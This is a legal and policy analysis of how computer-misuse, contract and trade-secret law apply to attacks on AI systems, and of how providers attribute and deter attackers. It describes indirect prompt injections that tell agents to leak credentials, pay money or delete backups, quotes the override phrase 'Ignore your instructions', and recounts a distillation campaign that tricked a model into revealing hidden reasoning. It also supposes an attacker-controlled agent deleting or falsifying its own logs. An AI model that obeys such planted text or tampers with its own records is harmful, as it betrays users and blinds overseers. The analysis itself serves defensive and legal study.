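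The damage offence fits most jailbreaks poorly. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that making a model perform a task its creators never intended would impair its integrity. Three of the same four people took a more careful approach in 2024 and looked for effects on other users. This is the better view, because an ordinary jailbreak leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. The offence fits better when a prompt knocks the service offline or corrupts the output other people receive.

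Albert and colleagues also suggest that the cost of responding to a leak could create liability under a related provision about intruders without authorization. That provision requires "damage and loss", according to the text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, so the cost alone shouldn't be enough.

Even a successful prosecution might bring only a misdemeanor conviction. Obtaining information becomes a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, but the value of instructions for making a bomb is hard to establish. It is also a felony if the offender acted for financial gain, but many jailbreakers don't. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, would reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful and dangerous prompts.

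### Instructions hidden for someone else's AI

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never interact directly with the AI system, because the victim's agent fetches the hidden text. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (*Cornell Policy Review*) that the CFAA does not cover such an attack, because the agent has valid credentials and enters only systems open to it, and the attacker enters none. Albert and colleagues also doubt that the CFAA applies, because the person who accesses the data is the innocent user, who does so unintentionally. Prosecutors could argue that the user was the attacker's tool, but Albert and colleagues call that theory novel.

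A ruling in August 2026 strengthens the doubt. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon through the user's browser. The appeals court held that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the user who accesses Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). If the same reasoning applied to an injected agent, the victim, not the attacker, would be the one accessing the stolen data. But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and that a different design might lead to a different result.

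The gap is probably smaller than Khanna suggests. A general rule of federal criminal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. An attacker who logged in to a stranger's email without permission would be breaking the law, so prosecutors could argue that causing the stranger's agent to forward the messages is also a crime. The rule applies only to prosecutions, so it wouldn't help a victim who sues.

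The damage offence may also cover some attackers, because it doesn't require access. One court has interpreted the offence's list of things that can be transmitted as anything that can be sent to a computer to make it do something, and a hidden instruction fits that definition well. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies, and points out that the harm depends on how the agent responds. Albert and colleagues add that it is arguably the innocent user who transmits the instruction. But the offence applies to anyone who "causes" a transmission, and a court has applied it to a company that placed a tracking file on people's computers.

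The result may therefore depend on what the instruction tells the agent to do. Khanna cites real instructions to leak credentials, to make a $5,000 payment and to delete backups. Deleting backups counts as damage under the statute, but leaking credentials does not. The payment looks more like wire fraud, a separate federal crime.

Defendants could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Albert and colleagues doubt that a damage claim over a plain English prompt such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive a constitutional challenge. In a 2008 dispute over students who planned to explain how to ride Boston's subway for free, a judge suggested that "information" in this offence means something technical, like code. But courts give less protection to language that serves only as an instruction to a machine.

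Most of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found don't seem to violate the CFAA. Telling an AI system to recommend a product doesn't give anyone unauthorized access or damage anything. The same goes for hidden text in job applications. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* cites a study of nearly 200,000 CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden text for screening software, mostly invented skills and work history.

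Other rules can still apply. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about $16,500 for hiding an instruction to the court's AI tool in a petition, although the tool had blocked it. A Connecticut judge penalised a similar trick in August. Bush and Gray believe this is the first such US decision (*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, 2026). Both courts relied on the duty of good faith towards the court, which doesn't bind an attacker outside a lawsuit.

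Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes making an authorized system act outside its user's objectives. Taken literally, that wording might also cover website owners who tell AI systems to leave their copyrighted text alone, so an amendment would need to require intent to steal or cause harm.

### Distillation and poisoning

Distillation copies a model through ordinary queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this did no damage and, on the narrow reading, broke no access rule, because the copier defeats no technical barrier. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would favour the narrow reading, so their conclusion matters more now.

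A provider could argue that someone who lies about their name or country to get an account never had valid permission. But the Supreme Court was worried about criminalizing people who use a pseudonym on Facebook, and signing up with an AI provider under a false name looks similar.

The provider has a better argument if it has already banned the company and ordered it to stay away. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that access after such an order was unauthorized. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a trial judge relied on that case in March 2026 when she ruled for Amazon against Perplexity. The appeals court set her order aside, but it treated Power Ventures as a different situation and did not overrule it. A distiller also couldn't easily use Perplexity's defence, because the distiller's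 own programs contact the provider's servers.

How the law treats data poisoning depends on the method. Someone who breaks into a server to alter a dataset commits an ordinary hacking offence. An attacker who instead feeds bad examples to a system that learns from its users doesn't bypass any access controls, but Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this very likely causes damage, since the model becomes less reliable.

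The hardest case is an attacker who buys a web domain that a training dataset points to. The attacker alters only their own website, and the AI developer downloads the material from it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the attacker knew the developer would do this and intended to damage the model. They would also have to show that the poisoned material caused the model's behaviour, which is difficult because models can develop behaviour that nobody planned.

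The table summarises how the CFAA applies. "Clear" means an existing offence fits without any new legal theory, though prosecutors would still have to prove the facts.

| Attack | Main legal issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling stolen keys | The thief has no authorization | Clear |
| Buying stolen access | Whether the customer knew | Disputed |
| Jailbreak that produces forbidden text | Whether a safety filter is a gate | Disputed, and fairly weak |
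| Prompt that retrieves another user's data | Whether the data sits in an off-limits area | Disputed, but stronger |
| Indirect injection that steals data | Whether the attacker or the user accesses it | Disputed |
| Indirect injection that deletes files | Whether the attacker causes the transmission | Disputed, but stronger |
| Hidden text that promotes a product or job candidate | No forbidden access and no damage | Probably not covered |
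| Distillation through false accounts | A breach of terms is not a closed gate | Probably not covered |
| Distillation through new accounts after a ban | Whether the ban closes a gate | Disputed |
| Poisoning through the attacker's own website | Intent, and who transmits the data | Disputed |
| Breaking into a server to alter training data | The attacker has no authorization | Clear |

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves these gaps open. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but does not mention people who attack AI systems. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* confirms that the order creates no new offences.

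### Contracts and trade secrets

Where the CFAA doesn't apply, an AI provider can rely on its terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* lists terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that restrict the use of their services or output to build competing AI. A customer who breaches such terms by distilling a model may owe damages, and a court may order the customer to stop. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but Ropes & Gray note that hiQ later accepted a $500,000 judgment over breach of contract.

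These terms may be hard to enforce. The same article argues that AI companies probably don't own copyright in their models' output. If they don't, federal copyright law may override a contract that bans copying the output. In many cases the company may also have no valid contract with the person it wants to sue, for example someone who got the output second-hand. A ban on building competing products could also violate antitrust law.

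A breach of contract isn't a crime, either, and damages generally only compensate the victim. Suppose a licence costs $100,000 and a distiller who doesn't buy one has a 10% chance of paying that amount in damages. The expected penalty is $10,000, so cheating is still cheaper than buying the licence. This is Bentham's problem of profitable offences that usually go undetected.

Trade secret law could do more, partly because it has its own criminal penalties. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished model weights fit this description well. The attacker must also have used "improper means". These include theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it.

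Bush and Gray think the case law favours treating prompt injection as improper. In 1970 an appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from a plane was improper, even though the flight was legal. In 2020 another court held that using a bot to collect data from a public website could be improper, because no human could have gathered so much by hand. That reasoning might cover a distillation campaign that used thousands of false accounts, since false names are also a form of misrepresentation.

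Trade secret claims are weakest on secrecy, because a provider sells its model's answers to the public and a distiller will argue that learning from them is lawful reverse engineering. When the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor of using prompts to extract its hidden instructions, the competitor replied that, by OpenEvidence's own account, any member of the public could do the same. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim, and no court has yet settled the question.

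### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the CFAA in ways that matter for AI. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, even if they obtain nothing. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent for that kind of access, so a court could give more weight to what the provider agreed to and less to whether a barrier blocked access. A jailbreaker who knows the access is unauthorized might therefore face greater legal risk in London than in California.

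The British Act is also easier to apply to indirect injection and poisoning. It punishes unauthorized acts committed with intent to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or with recklessness about whether they will do so. Causing an act counts as doing it, and the offender needn't have a particular computer in mind. The Act could therefore cover someone who plants a destructive instruction for any AI agent that happens to read it, though a court would still have to decide whether publishing text on one's own website is unauthorized.

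The European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to outlaw illegal access, at least where the offender infringes a security measure and the case isn't minor. Using stolen keys meets the security-measure condition, but it is unclear whether bypassing a safety filter does, much as it is unclear whether a filter counts as a gate. The directive's preamble states that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution, which makes distillation through false accounts hard to punish as hacking. Separate offences cover serious interference with systems and data. Each member state writes its own version of these rules, so the law an attacker faces may vary by country.

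### When the threat frightens the wrong people

Security researchers attack AI systems with the same prompts criminals use, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The CFAA has no general exception for good intentions. Albert and colleagues explain that "intentionally" in the statute refers to the access itself, so a researcher who gets past a login without permission is liable even if they mean to help. Companies sometimes use the word "hacking" loosely. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

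Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that broad terms of service mostly deter researchers, who read them and may abandon a project as a result. Ordinary users don't read the terms, and determined attackers don't care about them, so the paper called them "security theater". It also expected a narrow reading of the CFAA to improve security, because companies that can't rely on legal threats have more reason to fix their systems.

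Becker's rule shows why the threat of a lawsuit deters researchers much more than attackers. Suppose a researcher would gain the equivalent of $2,000 from testing a chatbot, and defending a lawsuit would cost $100,000. Researchers publish under their own names, so the company will know whom to sue. If there is a 5% chance that it sues, the expected cost is $5,000 and the researcher gives up. The attacker in the earlier example stood to make $50,000 and had a 0.75% chance of being punished. For that attacker, the expected cost of a $100,000 penalty is $750, which is too little to be a deterrent.

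Doubt about the law makes this worse. The researcher has to pay lawyers even if the court decides that the test was legal, while an anonymous attacker may never end up in court.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and uses it for extortion. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It is unclear whether "security flaw" includes a chatbot's willingness to give racist or dangerous answers, which many AI testers study.

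In March 2024, 23 AI experts proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts, since a ban can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit. More than 350 others soon signed an open letter in support. Albert and colleagues support these voluntary promises but would prefer Congress to narrow the CFAA.

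Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard promise that firms can adopt to authorize good-faith AI research. Congress had not rewritten the CFAA for AI by August 2026, when Ropes & Gray listed whether it would do so as an open question. In Britain, the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering a legal defence for researchers.

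Unlike the Justice Department's policy, voluntary promises can change whether the act is illegal. Access with the owner's permission isn't unauthorized, so a company that states clearly what outsiders may test removes much of the legal risk for people who stay within those limits. The promise covers only that company's systems, so a researcher who tests an agent connected to someone else's email service or database may also need permission from its owner.

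## Identifying the attacker

Even when an attack is clearly illegal, nobody can punish the attacker without identifying them. Attribution means linking an attack to a person, company or state with enough evidence to act on. For an AI provider, it usually begins with odd requests from an account whose owner gave a false name.

### From a request to a cluster of accounts

A single request seldom proves that the sender is an attacker. Anthropic gives an example, modelled on the distillation campaigns, of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any customer might send it, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

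Investigators then look for what the accounts share:

- Payment details. Few unrelated customers use the same card.
- Network addresses. These are weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or on the same VPN, a service that relays its customers' traffic, may share one.
- Timing. Accounts that start and stop together, or divide a job evenly, probably have one operator.
- Wording. Scripts tend to reuse a template, including its mistakes.
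- Aliases. The same username may appear on a forum or code-sharing site next to a real name.

Combining clues matters because attackers are rare. Suppose attackers run 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector flags 90% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the others. It flags 900 accounts run by attackers and 9,990 run by innocent customers, so only 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. The provider then narrows the list to accounts that share a payment card with an account it has already banned, which is true of half the attackers' accounts and one in 1,000 of the innocent customers' accounts. About 450 accounts run by attackers and 10 run by innocent customers remain, so 98% of the accounts on the list now belong to attackers.

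This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but resale networks break that assumption. A reseller may supply all its customers with the same cards and addresses. Anthropic also found one network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A cluster may therefore identify the reseller without revealing which customer ordered the attack.

### From accounts to a name

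Anthropic identified the three laboratories mainly from request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic published its conclusions and the kinds of evidence behind them, but not the records themselves, so outsiders can't check how strong the matches were.

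Often a provider's records identify an attacker only by a throwaway email address. Other companies hold further identifying information, and they may refuse to release it without a court order or subpoena. American prosecutors can subpoena a customer's name, connection times, network addresses and means of payment from an email or internet company, though they generally need a warrant to read the messages. A private company can sue unnamed "John Doe" defendants and ask the judge for permission to subpoena identifying records. Microsoft's 2024 case over stolen AI keys began with ten defendants it couldn't name. English courts can order a third party caught up in wrongdoing to reveal who was responsible.

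Each answer investigators get may lead only to another intermediary. A network address might belong to a VPN company that keeps no logs, or to a foreign firm that responds only to courts in its own country. Internet providers also reassign addresses, so investigators need the exact time of each request the attacker made, and they have to ask for the provider's records before those are deleted. Even then, an address identifies only an internet connection, not who was using it.

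### The records an AI system has to keep

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems that criminals have used or attacked. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani et al., 2026) catalogues the traces these systems leave and assesses whether existing methods can analyse them. Investigators can use existing methods to find out what a user typed and what the system did. They need new methods to link the two, because an agent's action may have little to do with anything its user typed. Without that link, they can't attribute the action to a person.

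*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines how to trace a harmful action by the AI agent OpenClaw to its source. An investigator starts from the action and reads the session transcript backwards, checking whether the agent's reasoning cites a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or only its own earlier reasoning.

Investigators can identify an attacker only if the system has kept the right records. For each request, it should store the account, key, time, network address and payment details, along with the prompt and the answer. For an agent, it should also store the reasoning, every tool call and its result, and any changes to memory or scheduled tasks. These logs create a privacy risk because they will contain innocent customers' conversations.

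An agent under an attacker's control might delete or falsify its own logs. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, therefore captures records where the agents can't influence them and has the recorder, not the agent, label where each piece of text came from. It also addresses what it calls "attribution laundering", in which an adversary spreads the steps of an attack across redundant agents. If two agents each do enough to cause the harm, it would still happen without either one, so a simple causal test that removes one agent at a time would find neither responsible.

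How much investigators can prove also depends on their access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves suspiciously. The firm using the model can use its logs to show that a document the system looked up doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. Only the provider, which has the training data, can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples.

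When the attacker uses an agent, the victim and the agent's provider each hold part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that the agent was OpenAI's, and the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim turn an observed interaction into a request the provider can match to one session.

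### Why a planted instruction leaves a weaker trail

A thief with a stolen key has to keep contacting the provider, and every request adds to the logs. A reseller also needs a shop and a way to take payment. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page, however, can publish it once and do nothing more. The victim's agent fetches the page, so the logs contain the victim's details and the page's address but nothing about the author.

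*AgentTracer* (2026) presents a method for tracing an attack as far as the page it came from. Starting from the agent's logs and a suspicious event, such as the deletion of a credentials file, the method determines whether an injection caused the event and, if so, which page contained it and which tool call fetched that page. It doesn't cover injections that only change what the agent writes.

Finding the author of the page the agent read is ordinary detective work. Investigators have to ask the hosting company who uploaded the text, and if the page is a forum or a shop's review section, the text may have come from another throwaway account. The attacker may also have changed the page since, so the system needs to save a copy when the agent reads it.

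An attacker who wants data or money is easier to trace, because stolen data has to go to a server and a payment to an account. An instruction to delete files has no such destination, so its author may be harder to trace, even though deletion is the kind of injection that the CFAA fits best.

### How much evidence each response needs

The U.S. standards below differ in both what the evidence must show and how strong it must be.

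| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Whatever the contract requires, often only reasonable suspicion | A customer loses a service and perhaps a product built on it |
| Lawsuit against unnamed defendants | A plausible claim and good reason to seek their names; to win, proof that the claim is more likely true than not | An innocent person loses anonymity and pays lawyers |
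| Public accusation | No fixed standard, but enough to defend a libel suit | Damage to the accused's reputation and the accuser's credibility |
| Sanctions, including the Entity List | For the Entity List, reasonable cause based on specific facts | A company loses suppliers, and its government may retaliate |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A person loses their liberty |

To ban an account, a provider needs evidence about the account but needn't know who owns it. The US Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, without establishing which employee did what. A conviction for hacking usually requires identifying a particular person and proving that person's intent. The evidence that Anthropic described might therefore justify banning thousands of accounts but fall well short of what is needed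 to convict anyone.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence itself. If innocent people face a chance q of the same punishment, staying honest no longer guarantees safety, and Becker's rule becomes

G > C + (p − q) × F

In the earlier example, the attack lost $5,000 on average once p reached 10%. If the authorities also impose the same $500,000 punishment on 1% of innocent people, not attacking loses $5,000 on average too, so the attacker has no financial reason to refrain. Attackers can cause such mistakes, for example by sending traffic through a rival's network or copying another group's wording.

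### The chain of probabilities

Before an attacker is punished, the victim has to detect the attack, someone has to link it to a person, that person has to be within reach of the authorities, and a court has to convict. With invented figures for each step, assuming that the previous ones succeeded,

p = 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0075

or 0.75%, the figure in the original version of that example.

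| Step | Initial chance | p if the chance rises by 10 points | p if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 0.90% | 1.5% |
| Link to a person | 10% | 1.50% | 7.5% |
| Person within reach | 30% | 1.00% | 2.5% |
| Conviction | 50% | 0.90% | 1.5% |

A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest step, linking the attack to a person. This step is probably also the cheapest to improve, since keeping better logs, checking payment details and sharing clues with other providers costs much less than negotiating an extradition treaty. But even perfect linking leaves p below the 9% at which this attack stops being worthwhile, unless detection also rises to 60%.

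Repeat attackers usually stay in the same country, so the average p of 0.75% doesn't match the risk that any one of them faces. For an attacker within reach, p is 2.5% per attack, which gives a 92% chance of conviction over 100 attacks if the attacks are independent. For an attacker out of reach, the chance stays at zero.

### What the official figures show

The invented figures are generous. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* covers offences under the Computer Misuse Act in the year to March 2025, the latest year with a full set of outcomes.

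| Stage | Offences | Share of recorded offences |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 55,576 | 100% |
| Referred to a police force | 2,202 | 4.0% |
| Closed with no suspect identified | 3,190 | 5.7% |
| Closed with a suspect but too little evidence or an unwilling victim | 916 | 1.6% |
| Charged or summonsed | 61 | 0.11% |

Some of the closed cases began in earlier years, so the rows don't follow the same offences from start to finish, but police brought charges in about one offence per 900 recorded. A year earlier, there were 147 charges and 27% fewer recorded offences. For crimes with a direct victim, such as theft and violence, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a charge rate of 6.3% for the year to March 2025 and 7.3% for the following year.

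Finding a suspect is the biggest obstacle, but not the only one. For every offence that led to a charge, police closed 15 others without a charge even though they had a suspect. Better attribution would help with some of those cases if it produced both a name and evidence that a court would accept.

Recorded offences are only a fraction of the total, since victims report about one in 14, according to a survey estimate cited in Turner's *ONS: 37% Increase in England & Wales' Computer Misuse Cases*. *Crime in England and Wales*, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), put the number of incidents against individuals at 663,000 in the year to June 2025 and 817,000 a year later. Comparing the 61 charges with the 663,000 incidents gives roughly one charge per 11,000 incidents. This is only a rough guide, because the periods differ slightly and the incident figures leave out businesses, 19%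 of which had been victims of cybercrime in the past year, according to the ONS.

Charge counts from the police system miss some prosecutions because other agencies may not report theirs. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) shows that 197 Computer Misuse Act offences reached a first court hearing in 2024–25, though one defendant can account for several. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) found that nearly 90% of hacking prosecutions in 2018 ended in conviction, but only 16% of those convicted went to prison.

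British cybercrime convictions show how much attribution matters. In *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted*, Williamson (2025) analysed a Cambridge University database of known cases and found that police officers and staff made up 42% of cybercrime convictions in 2024. Most had looked up information in police systems for improper reasons. Alice Hutchings, who runs the database, suggests that the share is high partly because forces can investigate their own staff fairly easily. An employee's searches are already linked to a known account, so the hardest step, identifying the person responsible, is nearly done.

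American figures are older and less detailed. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. That is higher than the British charge rate, but arrests come before charges, and the American reports include many ordinary online frauds.

### What attackers believe about the odds

Attackers don't see these statistics, and deterrence depends on the risk they think they face. Hutchings told Williamson that cybercrime offenders typically don't expect to be detected, so they give little thought to even a severe punishment. This is an expert's impression, not a survey result, and the forum users who put the risk of a police visit at 10–50% evidently thought they might be detected.

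Research on other crimes shows that people can misjudge the risk of punishment. In 2005 the criminologist Gary Kleck and colleagues compared local punishment rates with interviews of about 1,500 people in 54 large American counties and found essentially no relationship between perceived and actual risk. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran reported in 2011 that an arrest did raise young serious offenders' estimates of the chance of being caught, but only by about 6%.

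Most people who attack AI systems will lower their estimate of the risk of arrest as they gain experience. Suppose a new reseller of stolen keys puts the risk at 10% per theft, and believes this about as firmly as someone who has seen one arrest in ten thefts. After 40 more thefts without an arrest, the estimate falls to one in 50, or 2%. A provider that gets better at tracing attackers should therefore expect little deterrence until it has caught some of them and the others have heard about it.

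## Suspending accounts and making attacks less profitable

An AI provider can close an account without going to court, involving the police or knowing the customer's real name. It can also change its model's outputs so that an attacker who still has access gains less from them. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from distillation campaigns, so it is less informative about jailbreakers and people who steal API keys.

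| Measure | Main effect | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | Disruption, with a little denial | A mistaken ban can halt a business |
| Revoking stolen keys | Disruption | The owner has to update every program that uses the key |
| Identity checks | Denial, and a higher risk of being identified | Delay, less privacy, and no access for people without the right documents |
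| Limits on new accounts | Denial | Newcomers get a more restricted service |
| Warnings | Threat of punishment | Interruptions when the warning is mistaken |
| Withheld reasoning | Denial | Errors are harder to trace |
| Altered answers | Denial | Worse answers for anyone the provider mistakes for a copier |

Like the threat of a lawsuit, a ban frightens honest people more than attackers, because it punishes only those who value the account, such as a developer whose product depends on it. Someone copying a model through a throwaway account loses only a login. When a provider revokes a stolen key, the thief loses nothing of their own, and the victim is inconvenienced.

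Mistaken bans seem to happen. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer called Yobelock complained of losing an account for more than two weeks after running over 100 automated tests of prompts for marketing copy. Support staff reportedly ignored some messages and replied to others that the customer's email address didn't exist. This is only one customer's version of events, but automated testing could plausibly look like an attempt to copy the model.

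### Why bans fail when accounts are cheap

A copier will replace a banned account if

n × (v − f) > A

Here n is the number of exchanges (a prompt and its answer) that an account completes before the ban, v is what each exchange is worth to the copier, f is the provider's fee per exchange, and A is the cost of a replacement account.

The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The other figures in this example are invented. If each exchange is worth 6 cents to the copier and costs 1 cent, and a new account costs $10, the copier makes a profit of $23.50 per account, or $564,000 from 24,000 accounts.

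| Change | Profit per account |
|---|---|
| None | $23.50 |
| The ban comes after 335 exchanges | $6.75 |
| A replacement account costs $40 | −$6.50 |
| Each exchange is worth 90% less | −$12.68 |

Banning accounts twice as fast reduces the copier's profit but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it through bans alone, the provider would have to catch each account within 200 exchanges, and the copier could respond by spreading the work across more accounts. Making the answers less valuable is more effective. In the last row, each exchange is worth less than its fee, so the copier would lose money even if accounts were free to open and never banned.

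Resellers, which supplied the laboratories that Anthropic accused, weaken bans further. If the $60-a-month reseller in Google's figures uses stolen keys and pays $10 for each replacement, it could replace five accounts per customer every month and have $10 left. The customer pays $60 however many accounts the provider bans, and may not notice the bans.

Copiers also replace banned accounts quickly. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones took their place within hours. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that copiers used software that automatically switched to another access route when one was blocked. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the routes included cloud companies, services that bundle many models, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". A provider that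 bans a copier from its own service may therefore soon serve the same copier through a business partner.

It is hard to tell how often banned users return. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of a report OpenAI published in November. But 10,000 bans could mean 10,000 people caught once or one operator with 10,000 accounts. A provider can look for a banned customer's payment card or wording in new accounts, but this will miss the people who return more carefully, who matter most. The number of bans rose over the summer, which would be unexpected if earlier bans had persuaded most operators to quit.

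OpenAI now tries to remove whole networks of linked accounts at once. The operator then has to rebuild everything, which takes longer than replacing accounts one by one. But mistakes also do more harm, because proxy networks mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI says it aims to leave copiers with less material, higher costs and slower progress, which is deterrence by denial.

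### Making accounts harder to replace

Identity checks raise A. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra work therefore falls mostly on students, researchers and small companies. A check also links the account to a person, which makes the least likely step towards punishment more likely. Copiers can still pay other people to open accounts with genuine documents, so checks make accounts more expensive but don't stop copiers from getting them.

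A provider can also limit what new accounts receive. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning is particularly useful for training a rival model. Claude's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's program sends these blocks back with its next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Copiers found ways to exploit this exchange to obtain the reasoning as readable text.

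Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction introduced in response, which applies on several models to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. These accounts can't change the earlier part of a conversation and still keep the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic began with new accounts because abuse was most concentrated there. The exemption presumably made older accounts more valuable to copiers, but it doesn't extend to the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

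On most of its recent models, Anthropic also lets only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, use that block. One purpose is to stop copiers from moving harvested conversations to a new account after a ban. A banned copier then loses unfinished work as well as a login, and honest new users don't face an extra step at sign-up. The restriction can't recover reasoning that the copier has already turned into plain text.

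This also affects honest developers, who may need to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change a model's tools mid-conversation. They can instead tell the API to discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the amount of text the model produces, which customers pay for.

### Warning the user

Warnings cost a provider almost nothing, but the evidence that they work is modest. In the honeypot trials, intruders who saw a warning banner left sooner but came back just as often as those who didn't. An AI provider's warning could be more convincing because the provider can follow it by restricting the same account. But an attacker can also learn from it which prompts the provider has noticed. Warnings are therefore better suited to curious people testing a chatbot's limits than to organised campaigns.

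Some automated safeguards already interrupt users. Before widely releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI said its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API stops. A person who made an innocent request can therefore correct the mistake in the app, but a company's automated system may fail overnight while unattended.

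### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

The campaign grew quickly, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI first saw a little activity on 1 July. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI said it "fully disrupted" the operation that day. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its monitoring and fixed the flaw the operators had used.

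The 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious prompts each. If a replacement account cost $10, each of the four exchanges would have to earn $2.50 after fees to cover it. So the accounts were probably very cheap, the reasoning was very valuable, or the operators also used the accounts for other work. When each account sends so few suspicious prompts, only the pattern across accounts reveals a campaign.

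It is unclear which measure stopped the campaign. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, and 新智元 dates the repair to September. If that is right, bans and other controls ended the July operation before the flaw was repaired, and the repair mainly prevented a repeat. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence and was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

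The case is better evidence of disruption than of deterrence. The operators could still try other companies' models, since OpenAI said those had the same flaw. OpenAI shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and this could help other providers fix the flaw before the operators try their models.

### How quickly flaws have to be repaired

Theory gives some idea of what repairs can achieve. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, begin with a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round of testing, the defender has at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair succeeds and later updates don't undo it, then

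chance that any attack still works after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 attacks and the defender has a 5% chance of finding each one per round, it needs 225 rounds to bring this limit below 1%. OpenAI tries to meet the condition about later updates by turning attacks it has caught into regression tests, which check that a new version of the model hasn't reopened an old flaw.

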